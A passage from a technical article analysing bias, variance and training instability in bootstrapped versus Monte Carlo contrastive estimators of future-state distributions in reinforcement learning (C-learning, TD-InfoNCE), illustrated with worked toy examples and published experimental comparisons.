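| γ-model | Adversarial loss or likelihood | Generated states | Part of the model | Samples | With a normalising flow, not with a GAN |
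| TD²-CFM | Squared error on velocities | Partly generated states and their velocities | Part of the model | Samples | Yes, by a costly integral |
| Geometric time score estimators | Squared error on time scores | Time score at the next step | Not enforced | Log density | Yes, for the behaviour policy |

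## Where do bias and variance enter each estimator?

With unlimited data and exact minimisation, C-learning and TD-InfoNCE both recover the target policy's distribution over future states. In practice they learn from a finite dataset and small random batches, which causes two kinds of error. Variance is the part of the error that changes from one set of samples to the next and averages out as samples accumulate, while bias is the part that remains however many samples are used. The numbers below for the five-state example and a simpler two-state one are calculated from the definitions, not taken from the papers.

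### Correcting the policy one action at a time

Monte Carlo contrastive learning has low variance, but it estimates values for the policy that collected the data instead of the target policy. With 100 recorded futures after "short", its estimate for G has a standard error of about 0.03, which falls to about 0.003 with 10,000 futures. The bias is 0.81 in both cases (0.09 instead of 0.9).

Importance weights on the recorded actions remove this bias. A positive $H$ steps ahead depends on $H-1$ later actions, so its weight is

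$$\prod_{i=1}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_{t+i}\mid s_{t+i})}{\beta(a_{t+i}\mid s_{t+i})}.$$

At B, this ratio is 10 for "go" and 0 for "stray". The ratio averages 1, as it should, but its square averages 10. As an estimate of the value of "short", each weighted future has a variance of 8.19, compared with 0.09 for a future recorded under $\pi$. The weighted estimate therefore needs 91 times as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

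Successive decisions multiply the squared ratios, so ten decisions like the one at B give a mean squared weight of $10^{10}$.

Policies that differ only slightly can run into the same trouble if the horizon is long. If every decision has a mean squared ratio of $\rho$, averaging over the random offset $H$ gives a mean squared weight of

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\rho},$$

which is infinite once $\rho$ reaches $1/\gamma$. Suppose $\beta$ picks between two actions by a fair coin and $\pi$ prefers one of them 60 to 40. Then $\rho$ is 1.04, and the mean squared weight is a harmless 1.56 with $\gamma=0.9$ but infinite with $\gamma=0.99$. (Real trajectories end, so the true figure is finite, but it grows with their length.)

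### C-learning puts the weight on states

C-learning gives each random state a single weight, $w(s',a',x)=p^\pi(x\mid s',a')/p(x)$, however many decisions lead to that state. Imagine ten rooms in a row, each joined to the next by a red door and a blue door. The target policy always takes the red door, and the behaviour policy takes it 10% of the time. Trajectory weights would again have a mean square of $10^{10}$, but the state weights would be the same as if the policies were identical, because both policies visit the same rooms at the same times.

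More generally, the ratio of $\pi$'s future-state probability to $\beta$'s is the average of the trajectory weights over all recorded routes to that state. Averaging cannot increase the mean square of the weights, and the size of any reduction depends on whether routes merge. If every blue door led out of the building, later rooms would be rare in the data, and their state weights would be large, like the trajectory weights.

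The mean squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[w(s,a,x)^2\big]=\sum_x\frac{p^\pi(x\mid s,a)^2}{p(x)}.$$

The mean squared weight is $(0.1^2+0.9^2)/0.2=4.1$ for "short" at A and 5 for "go" at B, whose weights train the entry for "short". But if the policy ends up in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the mean squared weight is 1,000. Eysenbach and colleagues warn of high variance when the new policy's future is very different from the background distribution.

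If the weights are exact, the target is unbiased, even when the next state is random. The loss is linear in $w$, so sampling one next state at a time gives the right average. The soft-label version needs its weights $1+\gamma w$ to preserve this property. For example, at C the agent moves to G or D with equal probability, so when G is the random state, its label is 0.82 half the time and 0 otherwise. Weighting these labels by 5.5 and 1 gives an average label of 0.69, which corresponds to the correct odds of 2.25 for the bootstrapped part. Without the weights, the average label would be 0.41 and the odds only 0.69.

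The mean squared weight also overstates the noise late in training. The positive and negative terms for a random state $x$ together change the score $f(s,a,x)$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\gamma w-r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the current estimated ratio. For G after "short", $\gamma w$ is 4.5, so once $r$ reaches 4.5 the two terms cancel exactly every time G comes up. Monte Carlo learning draws its positives and negatives separately, so they cancel only on average. Even with data from $\pi$ and a perfect critic, the gradient for the same entry would have a standard deviation of 0.33 per positive-negative pair.

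Large weights are therefore most harmful early in training or where the next state is unpredictable. When a state with a weight of 1,000 first comes up and its estimated ratio is still near zero, the update raises that state's score about 900 times as strongly as an ordinary positive could.

### Related losses and the same weight

The squared-error loss for successor measures multiplies random states by the same frozen ratio, so it inherits the same mean square. However, its variance can be reduced if the ratio is an inner product $F(s,a)^\top B(x)$. The ratio's average effect over random states then depends only on the matrix $\mathbb{E}[B(x)B(x)^\top]$, which an algorithm can estimate from the whole dataset instead of sampling a new random state for each update, as Blier and colleagues point out. Contrastive losses can't use this method because of the exponential in their critic.

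The other way helps when the discount is close to 1. If an agent keeps returning to the same states, its distant future hardly depends on what it does now. The values of all actions then share a large constant, and the differences between actions are small by comparison. Blier and colleagues' "relative TD" subtracts the estimate at a reference state, which removes the constant and reduces variance.

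Generative methods, such as Farebrother et al.'s temporal difference flows, don't have this source of variance. If the model has learned that the policy ends up in the 0.1% state, it generates that state almost every time, whereas a batch of random states rarely contains it.

### TD-InfoNCE trades variance for bias

TD-InfoNCE's self-normalised weights can't exceed the batch size $N$, which limits their variance. But they always sum to $N$, even when every state in the batch should have zero weight.

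With $N=256$ and a target state that makes up 0.1% of the data, $0.999^{256}$, or 77%, of batches don't contain the target state. If the policy always ends up there, the correct weights in those batches are all zero. Normalisation still gives the other states a total weight of 256, divided according to their scores, however small. Averaged over many batches, the target state gets 23% of the weight instead of 100%.

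The bias in the trained critic is smaller than that, because its softmax runs over the same candidates as the weights. When a batch doesn't contain the target state, that state's score isn't in the softmax, so the batch doesn't lower it. For example, suppose a world has two states, one common and one making up 0.1% of random states. After some action, the agent spends one step in the common state and then stays in the rare one for good. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true future-state probability of the rare state is 0.9. Even with a perfect target network, the critic that minimises the TD-InfoNCE loss gives it a probability of only 0.68 with $N=256$ and 0.87 with $N=1{,}024$. Zheng and colleagues use the larger batch for the largest mazes in their offline tests, though they don't mention this bias as a reason.

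Where the data cover the policy's future well, the bias is negligible. For self-normalised estimates in general, the bias in the average of a function $h$ is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[w(x)^2\,(h(x)-\mu)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, provided that $N$ is much larger than the mean squared weight. Applied to the probability of G after "short", this is $-0.36/N$, or about $-0.0014$ with $N=256$. The standard error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, so in large batches the noise is the larger problem.

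Dividing $N$ by the mean squared weight gives a rough effective sample size. With $N=256$, it is 62 for "short" but only 0.26 for the 0.1% state.

These calculations address part of the gap between Zheng and colleagues' convergence proof and their algorithm. Zheng and colleagues describe the practical loss as a nested Monte Carlo estimator of the idealised loss, meaning that it applies a nonlinear function to one sample average before taking another. Only a larger $N$ reduces the resulting bias.

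The bias in the two-state example comes entirely from the denominator of the weights. The softmax being trained also contains a batch sum, but that sum doesn't cause the bias by itself. Monte Carlo InfoNCE has the same sum, yet its best critic has the right proportions at any batch size, because the true future state is always among the candidates. The same would be true of TD-InfoNCE with exact weights.

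### Errors in the bootstrapped target

If the critic is wrong at the next state, the error carries over to the current estimate, even with exact arithmetic and a large batch. Suppose the target network puts the ratio for G after "go" at 4 instead of 5. The estimated ratio for "short" is then 3.6 instead of 4.5. Each backup multiplies both the error and the true ratio by $\gamma$, so the error shrinks from 1 to 0.9 but the estimate is still 20% too low.

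An error in the initial guess fades as training goes on, but errors that recur at every backup build up. If a network can't represent the backed-up values exactly and adds an error of up to $\epsilon$ at each one, the total can reach $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $\epsilon$ with $\gamma=0.9$ and a hundred times with $\gamma=0.99$.

A finite dataset also leaves an error that longer training can't remove. If the dataset contains ten transitions from C and six of them lead to G, the critic learns a value of 0.6 for C and passes 0.54 back to "long" instead of 0.45. Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of error in their gridworld. When they gave the successor representation the true transition probabilities, its error went to zero, which suggests that the sampled transitions caused the residual error.

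### When does bootstrapping lower the variance?

A Monte Carlo target records one outcome, while a bootstrapped target averages over the possible outcomes. After "long", the recorded future ends in G or D at random, but the critic's value for G at C is 0.5 every time. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes this argument for a model that predicts whether a robot will complete its task. If the next-step prediction is correct, the two targets have the same mean, and the bootstrapped target's variance is lower by the average of $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the chance of success from the next state. At C, this reduction is 0.25.

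The next-step prediction, which that argument takes as given, is itself estimated from noisy data. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning*, include this noise in their analysis of tables of values for a fixed policy, updated in phases. In each phase, every state gets $n$ new trajectories of $k$ steps, and the algorithm bootstraps from the previous phase's estimates at the end of each trajectory. Even if the table starts out perfect, noise in the updates keeps the estimates fluctuating around the true values. Pan and Schölkopf prove that, for any $k$, the long-run variance is no higher than that of Monte Carlo estimation with $n$ complete trajectories.

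They attribute part of the reduction to pooling. Suppose ten recorded trajectories take "long" from A and another 1,000 start at C. Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of "long" from the ten trajectories, with a standard error of 0.14. Bootstrapping uses the value at C, which is estimated from all 1,010 trajectories, so the standard error is 0.014.

Bootstrapping is guaranteed to be no worse, but the two can be equal. Pooling helps most when transitions lead to many different states whose estimates have independent errors. If they all lead to the same state, averaging over them doesn't reduce the error in that state's estimate. "Short" always leads to B, so more transitions from A can't correct an error in the critic's estimate at B.

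Because the density ratio is a value function for state-goal pairs, the theorem should also apply to a tabular successor measure under a fixed policy. The theorem doesn't cover off-policy data, importance weights estimated from a batch, or neural networks.

Pan and Schölkopf also revisit a bound by Kearns and Singh (2000), under which the largest error after a phase is at most the sampling error in the first $k$ rewards plus $\gamma^k$ times the largest error before the phase. A larger $k$ therefore reduces bootstrapping bias but adds sampling noise. Pan and Schölkopf object that the bound omits the randomness of the states from which the algorithm bootstraps. Holding the number of samples fixed, they find that several short updates have no more variance than one long update covering the same number of steps.

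It is still unclear how much bootstrapping is best, even for ordinary value functions. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) derives error bounds for any number of recorded steps, but quotes earlier work that calls the efficiency of bootstrapping "a key open question".

### Mixing the two losses

C-learning's 2020 paper includes a simple compromise. It trains one classifier on both losses, with a weight of $\lambda$ on the bootstrapped loss and $1-\lambda$ on the Monte Carlo loss. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the relabelling ratio discussed earlier.) The objective to maximise is

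$$\begin{aligned}&\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\log C(s,a,s')+\gamma\lfloor w\rfloor_{\mathrm{sg}}\log C(s,a,x)+\log(1-C(s,a,x))\big]\\&\quad+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log C(s,a,s_+)+\log(1-C(s,a,x))\big],\end{aligned}$$

where $s_+$ is a later state of the same recorded trajectory. In the paper's implementation, half of each batch consists of random states, a fraction $\lambda/2$ of next states and a fraction $(1-\lambda)/2$ of recorded future states. The importance-weighted term shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$, so its variance shrinks by $\lambda^2$, or to 36% with $\lambda=0.6$. The recorded futures also supply distant positives that need no weights.

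The price is that some of the policy mismatch comes back. The best odds follow as before from dividing the total positive weight on $x$ by its negative weight:

$$r(s,a,x)=\lambda\Big[(1-\gamma)\frac{p(s'=x\mid s,a)}{p(x)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[r(s',a',x)\big]\Big]+(1-\lambda)\frac{p^\beta(x\mid s,a)}{p(x)}.$$

This is the density ratio for an agent that starts out following $\pi$, switches to $\beta$ with probability $1-\lambda$ before each later action, and never switches back. In the example, the value of "short" is $0.09+0.81\lambda$, while "long" stays at 0.45:

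| λ | Value of "short" for G | Value of "long" for G | Preferred action at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bootstrapped only) | 0.900 | 0.45 | "short" |
| 0.6 | 0.576 | 0.45 | "short" |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.45 | "short" |
| 0.4 | 0.414 | 0.45 | "long" |
| 0 (Monte Carlo only) | 0.090 | 0.45 | "long" |

The ranking is correct as long as $\lambda$ is above 0.44. This threshold rises with the number of decisions between the action and the goal, because the chance that the agent is still following $\pi$ after $m$ decisions is $\lambda^m$. With $\lambda=0.6$, that chance is 22% after three decisions and 0.6% after ten. The mixture can therefore correct $\beta$'s next few choices but not a long series of bad ones. The bias is smaller when the agent collects its own data, because much of its replay buffer then comes from policies similar to the current one.

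Eysenbach and colleagues used $\lambda=0.6$ for two simulated tasks with a Sawyer robot arm, pushing a puck and opening a drawer, and pure bootstrapping ($\lambda=1$) everywhere else. They call the mixture crucial for some of the Sawyer tasks but report that it made no difference on many others. Elsewhere in the paper they say that combining the losses worked best in practice, and they recommend starting at $\lambda=0.5$. The task-by-task settings suggest treating this as a starting point for tuning. (Anyone copying the paper's sample code should note that the first listing of the bootstrapped loss computes $w$ from an undefined variable, `s_future`. It should be the random state, as in the second listing.)

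### Bootstrapping after several steps

Another compromise is to follow the recorded trajectory for $h$ steps and bootstrap from there. Blier and colleagues derived this version for the squared-error loss in 2021. The same derivation for C-learning would give

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{h}\gamma^{i-1}\log C(s_0,a_0,s_i)+\gamma^h\lfloor w(s_h,a_h,x)\rfloor_{\mathrm{sg}}\log C(s_0,a_0,x)+\log(1-C(s_0,a_0,x))\Big],$$

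with $a_h$ drawn from $\pi$. The next $h$ states are all positives, and errors in the critic come back multiplied by $\gamma^h$ instead of $\gamma$. But the actions before step $h$ are $\beta$'s. In the example, $h=2$ is already enough to bring back the whole Monte Carlo error. The recorded trajectory from A includes the decision at B, which is the only one that matters, so the value of "short" falls to 0.09.

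In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) use a bootstrapped squared-error loss to learn representations for imitation, with the recorded behaviour as the target policy. They note that the multi-step version of this loss approaches contrastive learning as the number of steps grows. When the data come from several policies, the one-step loss estimates the future of the averaged policy, but contrastive learning does not. Adding steps therefore changes what the loss estimates, even when there is no separate target policy. In the earlier variant of the example, where episodes aiming for G all start at B, the value of "short" is 0.09 with one-step bootstrapping and 0 with two steps.

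Ordinary TD learning often averages over targets with different numbers of steps instead of choosing one. The λ-return gives the $n$-step target a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, so $\lambda=1$ means pure Monte Carlo and $\lambda=0$ means one-step bootstrapping, the reverse of the convention in C-learning's mixed loss. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the error with a linear model is at most $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best values the model can represent. With $\gamma=0.9$, this factor falls from 10 at $\lambda=0$ to 5.5 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 1 at $\lambda=1$.

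No λ-return version of C-learning or TD-InfoNCE seems to have appeared by late 2026. Without a correction for the recorded actions, such a version would estimate the future of a policy that, independently at each decision, chooses like $\beta$ with probability $\lambda$ and like $\pi$ otherwise. With $\lambda=0.4$, it would give "short" a value of 0.576, the same as C-learning's mixed loss gives with a weight of 0.6 on bootstrapping. Importance weights on the recorded actions would remove this bias, but in the example each decision like the one at B would again multiply the mean squared weight by ten.

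## What makes bootstrapped contrastive training unstable, and what keeps it under control?

Bootstrapping copies errors from one estimate to another. Each backup shrinks these errors when the estimates are stored in a table, but in a neural network, correcting one estimate also changes the estimates used to compute its targets, so the errors can grow.

### Why the convergence proofs only cover tables

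A model with a single parameter $\theta$ is enough to show the problem. (The example is a simplified version of one that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in the 1990s.) State 1 always leads to state 2, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The model predicts $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2. If the data contain only the transition from state 1 to state 2, the TD update with learning rate $\alpha$ is

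$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha(2\gamma\theta-\theta)=\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\theta.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, every update multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08, so $\theta$ grows from 1 to about 2,200 after 100 updates. Both predictions would be correct at $\theta=0$, but training moves $\theta$ away from that value.

The divergence comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them makes the example converge. With a table, updating state 1's value would not change state 2's. Monte Carlo targets would be zero from the start. On-policy data would include the transitions out of state 2, and if the episode ends there, updates on those transitions pull $2\theta$ towards zero. Together, one update from state 1 and one from state 2 then shrink $\theta$ by 32%.

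The contraction argument from the earlier proofs fails because it concerns the largest error over all state-action pairs, whereas training reduces the average error on recorded pairs. An exact fit to the target for state 1 changes $\theta$ to $1.8\theta$, which raises the error at state 2 from $2\theta$ to $3.6\theta$.

C-learning can diverge in the same way, and faster, because its ratios are exponentials of scores. Imagine two equally common states, $u$ and $v$, and an action that takes the agent to $v$ for good. The true density ratio for $u$ is zero. Let the critic's score for $u$ be $\theta$ at the recorded state-action pair and $2\theta$ at the pair that the target policy reaches next, which the data don't contain. Minimising the C-learning loss exactly gives

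$$e^{\theta_{\text{new}}}=\gamma e^{2\theta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=2\theta+\log\gamma.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a start at $\theta=0.5$, the estimated ratio rises from 1.6 to 614 in four rounds, although no true ratio in this world can exceed 2. (Any start below $\theta\approx0.105$ leads to the correct answer.)

TD-InfoNCE does better here because normalisation keeps its estimate finite, but the estimate is still far off. If the score for $v$ stays at 0, the idealised update sets the probability of $u$ at the recorded pair to $0.9\,\sigma(2\theta)$. From the same start, this probability settles at 0.885, while the correct value is zero.

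### What theory does guarantee

For linear models, *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) gives conditions under which Q-learning converges. These conditions compare the model's features under the actions in the data with its features under the actions it estimates to be best. The $\theta$ and $2\theta$ example diverges because of a similar mismatch, since the feature is 1 where there are data and 2 where the target comes from.

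*Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019) extends such results to wide enough neural networks. The parameters of a very wide network hardly move from their initial values, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. But the theorem for TD learning applies to squared errors and assumes that the data come from the policy being evaluated.

Another approach is to avoid using an estimate to compute its own target. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes learning a separate value for each number of remaining steps, where the value for $h$ steps bootstraps only from the value for $h-1$. The paper proves that its version of Q-learning converges to within a tolerance $\delta$ if the network can fit every target to within $\delta$. The drawback is that the method must learn one estimate per horizon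 instead of one overall.

*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) has the closest result for log losses. It proves that TD learning with a cross-entropy loss converges when the updates use samples, which is more realistic than the exact minimisation in the TD-InfoNCE proof. However, the proof still assumes a table with finitely many states and unbiased sampled targets, and self-normalised weights from a finite batch make the targets biased. No theorem seems to cover C-learning or TD-InfoNCE with a neural network.

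### Noise in a score raises the average weight

Even errors that average zero can push the targets up. Suppose the true ratio is 1, so the correct score is 0, and the critic's score is 0.5 too high half the time and 0.5 too low the other half. The weights are then 1.65 and 0.61, which average 1.13. Because the C-learning loss is linear in the weight, the critic learns this inflated average.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average weight is too large by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. As an illustration, assume that fresh, independent noise of this kind enters at every backup. The effective discount becomes

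$$\gamma\,e^{\sigma^2/2},$$

and the estimates grow without limit once it reaches 1. That happens at $\sigma\approx0.46$ with $\gamma=0.9$, but already at $\sigma\approx0.14$ with $\gamma=0.99$.

Smaller noise still inflates the learned ratios. In the five-state example, noise with $\sigma=0.3$ raises the effective discount from 0.9 to 0.941. The ratio for "short" then converges to 8.0 instead of 4.5, which would mean a 161% probability of being at G. The ratio for "long" rises by the same factor, so the agent still chooses correctly.

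The threshold explains why training tolerates so little error when the horizon is long. It does not predict when training will fail, because real errors are not independent. A network tends to make the same mistake repeatedly and at similar states.

Self-normalised weights remove this inflation, because the noise raises the numerator and the batch average by the same factor. Individual weights can still be wrong, but their total can't grow. Normalising C-learning's weights had little effect in the ablation by Zheng and colleagues, so inflation was probably not the main problem in those tests. C-learning can't normalise its weights this way when each random state is also the commanded goal.

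### Actions that the data don't contain

If the dataset has no examples of the target policy's next action $a'$ in states like $s'$, the critic's output for that pair is an extrapolation. Negative examples don't correct it, because they vary the candidate future state but always take the state-action pair from the dataset.

Goal-conditioned training makes such actions more likely. C-learning pairs each recorded state with random goals, including goals that no policy in the data pursued from that state, and samples an action from the current policy for each pair.

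Policy training then favors actions that the critic overrates, because it selects the actions with the highest scores. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each score has independent noise with $\sigma=0.3$. The highest score is too high by 0.46 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.6. If the policy always picks that action, the inflated ratio goes into the target for the previous step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the ratio grows by more than 40% per backup, although noise of this size would be tolerable for a fixed policy.

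An agent that collects its own data can recover from this error because it tries the overrated action, fails to reach the goal, and stores the transition that corrects the critic. With a fixed dataset the error remains, so offline training needs stronger controls.

### Slower and more cautious targets

A target network keeps the targets from changing as quickly as the critic. Eysenbach and colleagues move C-learning's target networks 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each step, so the targets lag about 200 updates behind it.

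This delay slows a feedback loop but does not stop it. In the $\theta$ and $2\theta$ example, if the critic always fits its target exactly, the target network's parameter grows by 0.4% per update and is 54 times as large after 1,000 updates. The delay also slows useful learning, since information about a goal ten steps away needs roughly 2,000 updates to travel back through the targets.

C-learning's released code takes the smaller of two target networks' predictions. This counters both the upward bias from noise and the selection of overrated actions, but it can overcorrect. With independent noise of $\sigma=0.3$ in each network, taking the minimum changes the average weight from 4.6% too high to 13% too low. In the five-state example, the ratio for "go" would then converge to 2.3 instead of 5.

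Huang and colleagues handle hidden variables in the data with a more systematic kind of pessimism. They minimise the estimated probability of reaching the goal over all transitions compatible with the recorded data, and prove that the result is a lower bound on the true probability.

### Capping the weights

Eysenbach and colleagues found that C-learning's weights became very large, probably because the classifier was overconfident, so they capped the weights. With a cap $W$, the bootstrapped part of a target can't exceed $\gamma W$, which keeps the estimates from growing without bound. In the two-state world, a cap of 2 holds the ratio for $u$ at 1.8. The true ratio is zero, so the cap again limits the error without removing it.

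A cap also distorts estimates that were correct. In the five-state example, a cap of 2 has these effects:

| Situation | True ratio for G | Ratio with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B, "go" | 5.00 | 2.30 |
| A, "short" | 4.50 | 1.80 |
| C | 2.50 | 1.15 |
| A, "long" | 2.25 | 1.04 |

"Short" still ranks above "long". But if C led to G 90% of the time, both actions would get a ratio of 1.8 instead of their true ratios of 4.5 and 4.05, because the cap erases differences between next states whose ratios exceed it.

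Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the cap as a planning horizon, beyond which the agent ignores the possibility of reaching a goal, and suggest $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a reasonable maximum. The exact backup supports a narrower reading, in which the cap limits the credit for staying at the goal. In this example, a cap of 2 stops that credit after about five steps. Distant goals keep their order, because a state that leads to G by a fixed route, with $m$ steps before the step that enters G, has a ratio of $2\times0.9^m$ instead of $5\times0.9^m$.

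Under the suggested rule, the cap would be 10 with $\gamma=0.9$ and wouldn't affect the five-state example at all. In general, it affects a goal where the agent stays for good only if that goal makes up less than $1-\gamma$ of the random states. The caps in the paper's control experiments don't follow the rule closely:

| Tasks | Discount | Cap used | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
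| Pen | 0.7 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Jaco arm, reaching | 0.9 | 2 | 10 |
| Finger and four Sawyer arm tasks | 0.99 | 50 | 100 |

The researchers used a cap of 20 across a range of discounts when predicting the futures of simulated walking robots. They report that the exact cap made little difference in later ablations, so there is no strong evidence for any particular rule for choosing it.

The discount was the most sensitive setting in the C-learning experiments. On Hand, Pen and the Jaco task, C-learning used a lower discount than the best Q-learning baseline (on Hand, 0.3 against 0.8). A low discount makes bootstrapping far more tolerant of errors, but with $\gamma=0.3$ the average look-ahead is only 1.4 steps in 50-step episodes. The paper doesn't establish whether instability was the reason for the lower discounts.

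### Vectors of unit length

The unit-length vectors in TD-InfoNCE implicitly cap the self-normalised weights. With a batch of 256, the largest possible weight is about 7.2 instead of 256.

The critic can give a single candidate at most 2.8% of the probability in such a batch, even when the correct label is 100%. Either the implementation has a temperature that the paper omits, or the method works despite heavily compressed ratios. Compression doesn't necessarily change which action ranks highest, so good control performance alone can't show which is true.

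### Staying close to recorded actions

A behavioural-cloning penalty addresses unseen actions at their source. It penalises the policy for choosing actions that differ from those in the data, so the critic has less extrapolating to do. For TD-InfoNCE's offline tests, Zheng and colleagues combine the policy objective with the squared distance to the recorded action, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. (The printed formula adds this distance to an objective that should be maximised, which would reward departures from the data. The sign should be negative.)

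The penalty also pulls the policy back towards $\beta$, including its mistakes. At B, $\beta$ chooses "go" only 10% of the time. Suppose the critic scores "go" at 1.6 and "stray" at −3 for goal G, and the policy maximises $1-\lambda$ times its average score plus $\lambda$ times the average log-probability of the recorded actions. The best policy is then:

| Weight λ on cloning | Probability of "go" at B | Value of "short" for G | Value of "long" for G |
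|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.16 | 0.45 |

A light penalty costs little when the critic clearly distinguishes the actions. A heavy one restores the original error, and the agent takes "long".

### Architecture, initialisation and overfitting

In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) looked for settings that make contrastive methods work on offline, image-based robot tasks. Their experiments use C-learning's bootstrapped loss, so the results don't establish what Monte Carlo training needs. The simulated manipulation dataset contained about 250,000 transitions, and the main ablations used three random seeds.

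Several choices made a large difference on a task that involves a drawer:

- A small image encoder with three convolutional layers succeeded 81% of the time, against 28% for the much larger ResNet-18.
- Initialising the final layers' weights within $\pm10^{-12}$ gave 82%, against 33% for $\pm10^{-4}$. Going down to $\pm10^{-16}$ made results worse again.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard size, and random cropping of the images were both critical.

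Removing layer normalisation lowered performance by 24.5% on a harder task, pushing a block and then opening a drawer. The researchers suggest that layer normalisation balances the size of features and stops different parts of a varied dataset from interfering with each other. It also matters for bootstrapping because it fixes the scale of the last hidden layer, so an unusual action can't produce an arbitrarily large score unless the layers after the normalisation have large weights.

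The effect of the tiny initial weights is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to alignment, meaning that the vectors for state-action pairs and their future states start out close together. More stable early targets may not explain it. Scores near zero do give importance weights near one, but if the critic is a plain inner product, initial weights of $\pm10^{-4}$ should also give scores very close to zero. A slower learning rate at the start didn't reproduce the benefit.

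The recommended batch size is 2,048, and gains levelled off beyond a certain size. Vectors with 16 dimensions did considerably better than ones with 128 or 512. The larger encoder, ResNet-18, seems to have failed because the policy overfitted, since the cloning loss on held-out data began to rise after 50,000 gradient steps. The cloning penalty, though itself a safeguard, therefore had to be combined with image cropping to limit overfitting. With all these choices, the policy's loss oscillated less than in the original implementation of contrastive RL.

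TD-InfoNCE also uses larger networks than the original contrastive RL. Zheng and colleagues use four hidden layers of 512 units instead of two of 256, and increase the width to 1,024 units per layer for the largest offline mazes. They attribute the increase in network size to the $N^2$ negatives in each batch, and gave the baselines networks of the same size. They list complexity and additional hyperparameters among the method's limitations.

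### What Monte Carlo training avoids

Monte Carlo contrastive learning uses recorded states as targets, and these don't change when the critic does. Noise in the critic's scores therefore can't inflate the targets, and the policy's bias toward overrated actions can't affect the critic's training on a fixed dataset. The policy can still choose an unseen action with a misleadingly high score, so Monte Carlo contrastive RL also used a behavioural-cloning penalty in its offline experiments. Its InfoNCE version needs the log-sum-exp penalty described earlier.

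In the C-learning paper's one direct comparison of training length, Eysenbach and colleagues trained models to predict the futures of simulated walking robots. They trained Monte Carlo C-learning for 30,000 batches but stopped the bootstrapped version after 3,000 because they saw overfitting after that. Both versions used the same small network and the same data. This single observation doesn't distinguish ordinary overfitting from errors that build up through the targets. For a later visualisation, the researchers trained the bootstrapped version for 30,000 batches on other datasets of 100,000 transitions each.

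*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids bootstrapping altogether. It trains a robot model on 167 billion tokens with a contrastive loss whose goals are written instructions, and it cites avoiding bootstrapping errors as an advantage of contrastive RL. Its training weights come from the recorded time remaining until the task is complete, so they don't depend on critic output. This approximation relies on expert demonstrations, where the recorded behaviour is already close to what the robot should learn.

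## Which method predicts future states more accurately from the same data?

Bootstrapped losses had the lower error in most direct comparisons, but the comparisons are few and small, and mostly on-policy. They require an environment where researchers can calculate the true future-state distribution. In a gridworld this takes one matrix inversion. Let $T_0$ hold the probability of each next cell after each cell and action, and let $T$ hold the same probabilities when the policy chooses the action. Then

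$$P=(1-\gamma)\,T_0\,(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$$

gives $p^\pi$ for every combination of state, action and future state. The inverse equals $I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots$, so it adds up futures of every length.

### Random policies in a small grid

Eysenbach and colleagues used this formula in 2020 to test C-learning in the same noisy 5-by-5 gridworld as their relabelling tests. C-learning and Q-learning with relabelled goals had the same small network (32 hidden units) and 1,000 training steps. The measure of error was the KL divergence,

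$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the prediction. It is zero for a perfect prediction and grows quickly if $q$ is tiny where $p$ is not.

The Monte Carlo and bootstrapped versions of C-learning were about equally accurate at predicting future states under the policy that collected the data. Q-learning's error was more than three times as large.

For the off-policy test, the researchers drew two random policies, collected data with one, and predicted future states under the other. Bootstrapped C-learning had a 14% lower KL divergence than Q-learning. Monte Carlo C-learning did poorly, as expected, because it estimated future states under the policy that collected the data.

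This is the most direct test of what the bootstrapped loss is for, but it is a mild one. Two policies drawn this way, with four actions to choose from, share 57% of their action probability on average, whereas $\beta$ and $\pi$ share only 10% at B in the five-state example. The grid's moves are also deterministic, so trying an action once in a state shows where it leads. It is unclear why Q-learning's error was more than three times C-learning's on-policy but only about 16% higher than C-learning's off-policy.

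### Walking robots

Eysenbach and colleagues compared predictions with recorded futures because nobody can calculate the true distribution for a simulated walking robot. They used trajectories from trained agents on three locomotion tasks and held back 20% for testing. The target was the average of the next 100 recorded states, weighted by the discount. The baseline was a one-step model run repeatedly on its own predictions.

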